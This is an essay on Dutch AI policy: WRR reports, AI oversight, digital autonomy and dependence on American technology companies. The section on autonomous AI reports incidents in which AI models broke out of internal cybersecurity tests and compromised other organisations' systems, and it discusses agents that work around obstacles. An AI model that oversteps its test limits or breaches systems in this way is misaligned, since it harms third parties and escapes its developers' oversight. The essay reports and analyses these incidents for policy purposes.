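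More than fifty professors and other experts disagreed. In a petition described in VU Amsterdam's *Broad coalition of experts calls on establishing an independent AI Council* (2026), they asked for a statutory AI council and noted that Britain, Germany, France and Belgium already had central advisory structures. Prime minister Jetten now supports a national AI safety institute, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). The cabinet is still considering one on the British model, with an advisory report due in December, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*.

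Government policy has moved closer to the WRR's other ideas. The cabinet's new AI strategy, published on 6 November 2026, selects five fields: health care, energy, food production, security and high-tech industry. It also plans to consult citizens in 2027 and 2028, according to IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026). The choice of fields is close to the AI identity that an earlier cabinet turned down in 2022, and the consultation fits the task of engagement. It is hard to tell whether the WRR persuaded anyone, because five years of rapid progress in AI could have led a cabinet to the same choices. Money remains scarce. The strategy's only amount is 120 million euros for a European project, which the cabinet had already set aside, and Volt's leader Laurens Dassen called the plan a "toothless tiger".

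The term "system technology" has also caught on. D66 used it in the 2023 debate, and Waag's *WRR Rapport 105 — Opgave AI* calls the report the flagship Dutch policy framing of AI. (Waag is an Amsterdam research organisation whose director and chief technology officer reviewed the text before publication, so it is not a neutral judge.)

### Does the comparison suit AI that acts on its own?

The WRR's approach works for many practical questions. In February 2026, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels* (Zwinkels, 2026) asked the government whether AI assistants should be allowed to buy things and sign contracts for their users, and if so, for which purposes. The approach suits this question well because an assistant that orders groceries needs different limits from one that takes out a mortgage, and banks, consumer groups and users all know things that the developer doesn't.

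The comparison with electricity is weaker when it comes to danger. Electricity hurts people when an installation fails or someone misuses it, and an inspector can check the installation beforehand. An AI agent that runs into an obstacle may look for a way around it. In September 2026, senator Nicolaï asked whether Dutch security law could deal with a threat that comes from an AI system's own behaviour, without any hostile person or state behind it (*Vragen van het lid Nicolaï*, 2026). Nicolaï was responding to a series of incidents in which OpenAI's models broke through the limits of internal cybersecurity tests and compromised other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

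In these incidents, the models broke into other people's systems while their developer was still testing them, which does not fit the story of a technology that leaves the lab and then causes problems in society. The WRR wanted supervision to depend mainly on context, but a health inspector or an energy regulator would have had nothing to inspect yet. Sheikh and colleagues warned that no sharp line separates the laboratory from society, but their five tasks are mostly about what happens once people start to use AI. They give a government little guidance on what a developer may do before that.

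The WRR's preferred way of learning is also harder to apply to agents. It advised the government to start with small projects, evaluate them and expand the ones that work. That is sound advice for a benefits agency, and following it might have spared many parents in the childcare scandal. But it only works if early mistakes stay small, and an agent can repeat the same mistake across many systems before anyone has evaluated the first one.

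Defenders of the report can reasonably answer that unpredictability was its central claim. The WRR did not foresee agents breaking out of a test, but it asked for a centre that would spot new developments and bring them to politicians. Dutch security agencies concluded in December 2024 that AI acting on its own and gaining control over people was not a threat for the time being, and Nicolaï had to ask in 2026 whether they had revised that view. Such a centre might have raised the question earlier. But its staff would have needed to understand the most advanced models, and the proposal was mainly to bring existing knowledge together.

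### General AI and the human-written report

Neither the WRR's ten recommendations nor its closing one deals with keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The introduction to *Mission AI* mentions uncontrollable AI in films and in a 2017 news story about Facebook programs that had supposedly invented their own language. The cabinet summarised the task of demystification as correcting both unjustified doom scenarios and excessive expectations.

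There was good reason to demystify AI in 2021. The childcare scandal had nothing to do with superhuman machines, and talk about killer robots could easily distract politicians from what the tax administration was doing. In the interview, Prins said that inflated expectations lead to disappointment and careless use, while exaggerated fears lead people to reject a technology that could help them. She did not discuss the risk that officials dismiss a fear as exaggerated and it turns out to be justified. By late 2026 that omission looks serious, because a senator is asking ministers about agents that have already escaped their tests. Demystification is still worthwhile, but a government has to keep checking which claims are myths, because some become true within a few years.

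Members of parliament raised the subject before the cabinet did. In the January 2023 debate Rajkowski, speaking also for the Party for the Animals, asked how developers could make sure that advanced AI keeps acting on human values. Adriaansens thanked her for an innovative suggestion and promised to raise it in the EU negotiations. In written questions in the Tweede Kamer in 2024, members of one parliamentary group said they still found the government's view of artificial general intelligence not very concrete and asked whether it was working on a strategy.

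The report's most dated passage is about writing. Sheikh and colleagues open with a 2020 *Guardian* article by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and remark that humans had written much of it. By the newspaper's account, editors had cut and combined eight essays by the model, which is closer to editing than to writing. Sheikh and colleagues then state that humans wrote all of *Mission AI* and say they expect people to keep writing advisory reports and most journalism. Fourteen months after the Dutch edition appeared, Rajkowski told the committee debating it that she and a colleague had published a newspaper article written entirely by ChatGPT. The English edition came out six days later with the passage unchanged, because the WRR had adapted the text for foreign readers without updating it.

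The passage's forecast of what machines could do proved wrong almost immediately, but its view of who should answer for advice to a government holds up better. Although a language model can now draft a report of this kind, the members of the WRR still have to decide together what they are willing to publish as their own.

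## Dependence on foreign technology companies

Dutch ministries, hospitals and universities do much of their work on software and servers from a few American companies. *Mission AI* treated relations with other countries as one of five tasks. Prins has since given dependence on these companies much more attention, but she first approached it as the practical problem of what a government can do when a digital system that everyone needs stops working.

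### When vital systems fail

The WRR published its Dutch report on digital disruption in 2019. Prins chaired the project, according to the WRR's *Project team Digital disruption*. The English edition, *Preparing for Digital Disruption* (Schrijvers, Prins and Passchier, 2021), assumes that serious incidents will happen however much a country spends on security. Governments have plans for dealing with natural and industrial disasters, but their cybersecurity plans mostly mention a major failure as a reason to take prevention more seriously, and seldom set out what to do after one.

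The Netherlands had its first warning in 2011, when hackers forged certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch company. Browsers use these certificates to check that a website is genuine, and the government relied on DigiNotar for its own. Microsoft and other browser makers threatened to reject all DigiNotar certificates, which would have stopped customs clearance, among other things. Prins wrote about the case in a law journal that year. The case illustrates the limits of a government's power when vital systems are in private hands. Dutch ministers could ask Microsoft to wait, and it briefly held back its update in the Netherlands, but they had no practical way to compel it.

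Systems also fail without an attack. In 2017 a typing error took down part of Amazon's cloud. In June 2019 routine maintenance left Google's cloud unable to carry a third of its traffic, and the slowdown delayed Google's repairs. These outages lasted only hours, and Schrijvers and colleagues thought it unclear whether the large providers could cope with a longer one. They cite an estimate by the insurance market Lloyd's that a failure of cloud services in the United States would cost between 5 and 53 billion dollars.

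The WRR's *Digital disruption* called for preparation for such failures to become a stated goal of security policy. Organisations would need fall-back options, ways to isolate an infected system, and regular exercises. The government would need a clearer picture of which services depend on which suppliers, and an order of priority for helping victims. Schrijvers and colleagues also proposed more legal powers to intervene during an incident and better coordination in Europe. They suggested that the government look into a "cyber pool" as part of a wider question about compensation and insurance for the damage.

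The comparison with firefighting illustrates the case for new powers. Firefighters can enter a burning building without the owner's permission, but in 2019 it was much less clear what an official could do about a private company whose systems were endangering others. Under the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, regulators can now give binding instructions to companies in essential sectors. Such powers are weaker against foreign suppliers. A Dutch minister might be able to make a hospital disconnect its systems, but could hardly make an American provider repair Dutch servers first.

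### Five meanings of digital autonomy

In 2019 the main worry was that a system might break down or be attacked. A few years later it was also that a foreign government might use Dutch dependence as leverage. *Nederland in een fragmenterende wereldorde* (Prins, Segers and colleagues, 2024), a WRR report on geopolitics, examined what a more divided world meant for the Netherlands. Its English summary, *The Netherlands in a fragmenting world order* (WRR, 2024), predicts more frequent tension between Dutch security, prosperity and values. American cloud services are a good example of this tension, since they help Dutch organisations work efficiently but expose them to decisions made in another country.

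Politicians usually call the remedy "digital autonomy", the ability to act independently in digital matters. In March 2025 parliament's committee on digital affairs asked what this means for AI and how to measure it. Sheikh and Prins (2025) replied in *Factsheet Digitale strategische autonomie* that the term covers five different goals.

| Goal | What to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compete in AI | Market share, company size and profitability | None given |
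| Dominate a market, so that others depend on you | Market concentration | ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines |
| Be able to offer public alternatives, even if they cannot compete commercially | None given | Nextcloud, for storing and sharing files; AMdEX, for exchanging data |
| Control technology through laws and standards | How far the conditions are actually met | The AI Act; "sovereign cloud" |
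| Prevent a foreign actor from disrupting a technology | No firm indicator; organisations increasingly map their suppliers | ASML's dependence on American parts and Chinese raw materials |

Chipmakers have no good alternative to ASML's machines, so the Netherlands is highly autonomous when judged by market position. But the United States or China could still disrupt the company by withholding parts or raw materials, a risk that market share does not measure.

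According to Sheikh and Prins, the goal that politicians most easily forget is creating public alternatives. A service that would never make a profit can still give a public body some independence. Nextcloud is an imperfect example because a private German company develops it, but its software is open source and a university or ministry can run it on its own servers.

Sheikh and Prins advise against choosing one definition for everything. They want politicians to decide for each application what they are trying to achieve, with which partners, and which dependencies they can accept. This is sensible, since nobody can be independent of everyone in a global supply chain. However, they don't discuss the risk that a cabinet choosing its definition case by case could pick the one on which it scores well. To prevent this, the cabinet would have to choose the definition before measuring.

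They also distinguish autonomy in AI, which concerns who makes the models and applications, from autonomy *with* AI. The latter concerns whether sectors that matter to the Netherlands, such as agriculture, logistics and health care, can innovate with AI without becoming dependent on a dominant foreign company. A country with no leading AI developer could still have reasonable autonomy with AI, for example if its hospitals keep control of their data and can change suppliers.

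### How the Netherlands scores

Sheikh and Prins used five indicators from *Mission AI* to measure the overall strength of a country's AI sector. The Netherlands does best on fundamental science, with leading researchers and many AI labs, although funding grows faster elsewhere. The supply of good datasets varies by field and is much weaker than in the United States, partly because Dutch organisations lack common standards. In hardware, the country has good networks, as its 5G coverage shows, but depends heavily on the United States for advanced chips. Dutch companies have less access to patient capital than their American and Chinese competitors. Government support is hard to measure, but Sheikh and Prins had the impression that many other countries had more momentum.

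They add that success in AI increasingly depends on combining it with cloud services, chips, raw materials and networks. Their examples are Stargate, the American data centre programme, and the Chinese systems DeepSeek and Manus. The Netherlands and the EU trail the United States and China in this as well.

The cabinet replied on 21 August 2025 in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2025). Minister Karremans and state secretary Van Marum accepted the proposed indicators and said they already used many of them. They preferred a broader definition, under which the Netherlands should be able to make its own choices in every field, unhindered by problems in AI. Strength elsewhere could then partly offset a weak position in AI.

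Karremans and Van Marum saw no need for new monitoring tools because they thought the task was already clear enough. Their figures do make the direction clear. They cite estimates that the United States had 74 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and the EU 4 to 5 per cent. Private investment in AI in 2024 was 109 billion dollars in the United States and 19 billion in Europe, including Britain.

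Evidence that a country is behind does not show whether its policy is helping. The cabinet's progress report relies mainly on the national statistics office, whose AI monitor covers the adoption and production of AI, along with education and the labour market. A company that buys an American AI assistant adds to the adoption figures but also becomes more dependent on foreign technology. The cabinet does examine strategic dependencies through other sources, but it has not committed to regularly measuring whether dependence is falling.

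### Prins on big tech at universities

Prins spoke more personally about this dependence in an interview with Univers in early 2026. She agreed that it was ironic to hold the interview over Microsoft Teams. Her university was testing Nextcloud, which also offers video calls, but few people there knew it and she thought Microsoft's product was better. For her, the important question was whether people would accept somewhat lower quality in return for more independence.

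She described dependence as reliance on a whole ecosystem. A cloud company that stores a university's data will also offer it AI applications, and staff and students add apps on their phones. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they make the ecosystem hard to leave. *iOverheid* had found something similar about linked government databases.

Prins also said that cloud companies can train their AI models because so many people use their services. But contracts with business customers often rule out training on their data without permission. The income from cloud services does help pay for the models.

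Prins was impatient with colleagues who wanted to get rid of big tech, and thought they should start with their own use of it. She guessed that, if polled, about ninety per cent of lecturers and researchers would admit to using ChatGPT or Copilot. If the university's board banned these tools, they might well object that academic freedom lets them choose their own teaching materials.

This is a fair complaint about inconsistency but a weak remedy. A lecturer who gives up Teams while everyone else keeps it mostly makes her own work harder. Her doubts in *Property and Privacy* about individual bargaining apply to a lone boycott too. Her other suggestions deal with this better. She wants a vanguard to try alternatives together, and universities to make more use of SURF, their shared IT organisation, which already offers networks, storage and security. She also proposed, with a laugh, a "big tech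 independence day" at the start of the academic year.

Prins said the government must act now to protect citizens against the excesses of big tech, rather than wait for people to change their habits. She said patience is needed only for the alternatives, which will take time to become good enough.

### The WRR's 2026 report on economic power

In the same interview, Prins said the WRR would publish a report on strategic autonomy in the summer. She expected it to supplement the advice of Peter Wennink, a former head of ASML, who had urged the cabinet to invest heavily in technological independence. She almost certainly meant *Europe in the Era of Geoeconomics* (2026), which the WRR presented on 27 August. Its Dutch title translates as "Strategic action".

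The WRR argues that China and the United States increasingly use trade and technology to put pressure on other countries, and that Europe depends on them in more vital areas than they depend on Europe. Better innovation policy is necessary but will not solve this alone. According to its *Geoeconomics requires rebalancing trade and boosting innovation* (2026), Chinese products are often more than 30 per cent cheaper than European ones, partly because of low wages, state subsidies and an undervalued currency. If Europe pays to develop a technology and then leaves its market open to products at these prices, it may spend a lot of public money and still lose the industry.

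The council therefore wants Europe to change its trade and innovation policies together. It recommends much stricter conditions for China, including the same requirements and bans that China imposes on European companies, as NPO Radio 1's *Minister Berendsen steunt oproep WRR* reported. It also favours import tariffs. To promote innovation, it wants governments to set ambitious goals, let several companies compete and keep funding only the successful ones.

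The advice most relevant to Prins's concerns is that public bodies should buy cloud services together. Public procurement amounts to about 14 per cent of the EU's gross domestic product, according to IO+'s *Free market has become geopolitical, and Europe is falling behind* (2026). Municipalities, ministries and European institutions now buy cloud services separately, which favours the large American providers. Joint buying might give a European provider enough customers to grow. IO+ also reports that the WRR wants the Netherlands to take the initiative on a European innovation agency modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. Smaller groups of countries could start if the whole EU cannot agree.

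Much of the report's trade advice is aimed at China, but the dependence Prins described to Univers is mostly on American companies. A tariff on Chinese goods would not reduce a university's dependence on Microsoft. Joint procurement could, but only if public bodies are willing to choose a European service that may be worse at first.

Foreign minister Berendsen welcomed the report the day it appeared and said that dependence on the United States for security and on China for raw materials left Europe too weak. A few days later, WRR member Ab Klink and analyst Paul Verhagen discussed on the radio whether Europe could withstand a trade conflict with China and whether there was a smarter way to save its industry, according to NPO Radio 1's *China verstikt de Europese industrie* (2026).

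Christian Democrat members of parliament Lohman and Bühler (2026) asked the cabinet about the finding that Europe's vital dependencies are growing, in *De aanpak van strategische afhankelijkheden en de verwerking van kritieke grondstoffen*. Trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) wrote on 23 September that the ministries needed more time to answer, in *Uitstel beantwoording vragen van de leden Lohman en Bühler*. The cabinet does not seem to have published its formal response to the report by early December 2026.

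### What independence would cost

Critics of digital autonomy can object to its economic cost, which Prins and the WRR partly concede. New trade barriers could raise prices and provoke retaliation. The Netherlands has a lot to lose because its prosperity depends heavily on trade. The volume of world trade grew by 18 per cent between 2014 and 2024, to a record level, according to the Dutch economics journal ESB (2026).

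Quality may be a bigger obstacle than Prins suggests. "A little less quality" may describe a switch from Teams to Nextcloud, but the gap could be much larger with advanced AI because the EU has so little of the world's computing power. The cabinet wrote in its 2025 letter that the Netherlands needs stable access to the most powerful AI, and that the pursuit of autonomy should not hold back innovation unnecessarily. A hospital that gives up a better diagnostic system to become more independent risks worse diagnoses for its patients.

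Local suppliers are not clearly more secure either. Hackers broke into DigiNotar, which operated from the Netherlands. A large American provider can usually afford more security specialists than a small European one. Moving to the smaller company may therefore lower the risk that a foreign government cuts off the service but raise the risk of a successful attack. Sheikh and Prins put both risks under the same goal, preventing disruption from abroad, although reducing one can increase the other.

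A small country is also limited in what it can build. De Haas, Rijkers and Timmer (2025), in *KVS Preadviezen 2025*, a volume of essays by economists, conclude that more autonomy for the Netherlands has become an illusion in many policy areas and that constructive involvement in Europe would serve it better. This is only a limited objection to Prins, because the factsheet notes that Dutch autonomy is a realistic ambition in only a few of the five senses, and the WRR's 2026 proposals are largely European.

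In January 2025, the Dutch Court of Audit reported that ministries had often started using public cloud services without properly assessing the risks. Sheikh and Prins cite the audit to show that the government's rules do not yet give it real control. The audit also weakens the claim that American services are the safe choice, because a ministry can hardly know how safe a service is without assessing it. But it provides no evidence that European services would be safer or cheaper, or of how much quality a ministry would lose by switching.

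The WRR's 2019 advice offers a cheaper way to deal with part of the problem. A ministry can keep using Microsoft's products while maintaining a simpler backup system for email and documents, which its staff practise using from time to time. The backup would let the ministry keep working through a long outage or a political dispute, and the exercises would show which services it cannot do without. This approach would not give Europe an AI industry, and it would help little where no comparable replacement exists.
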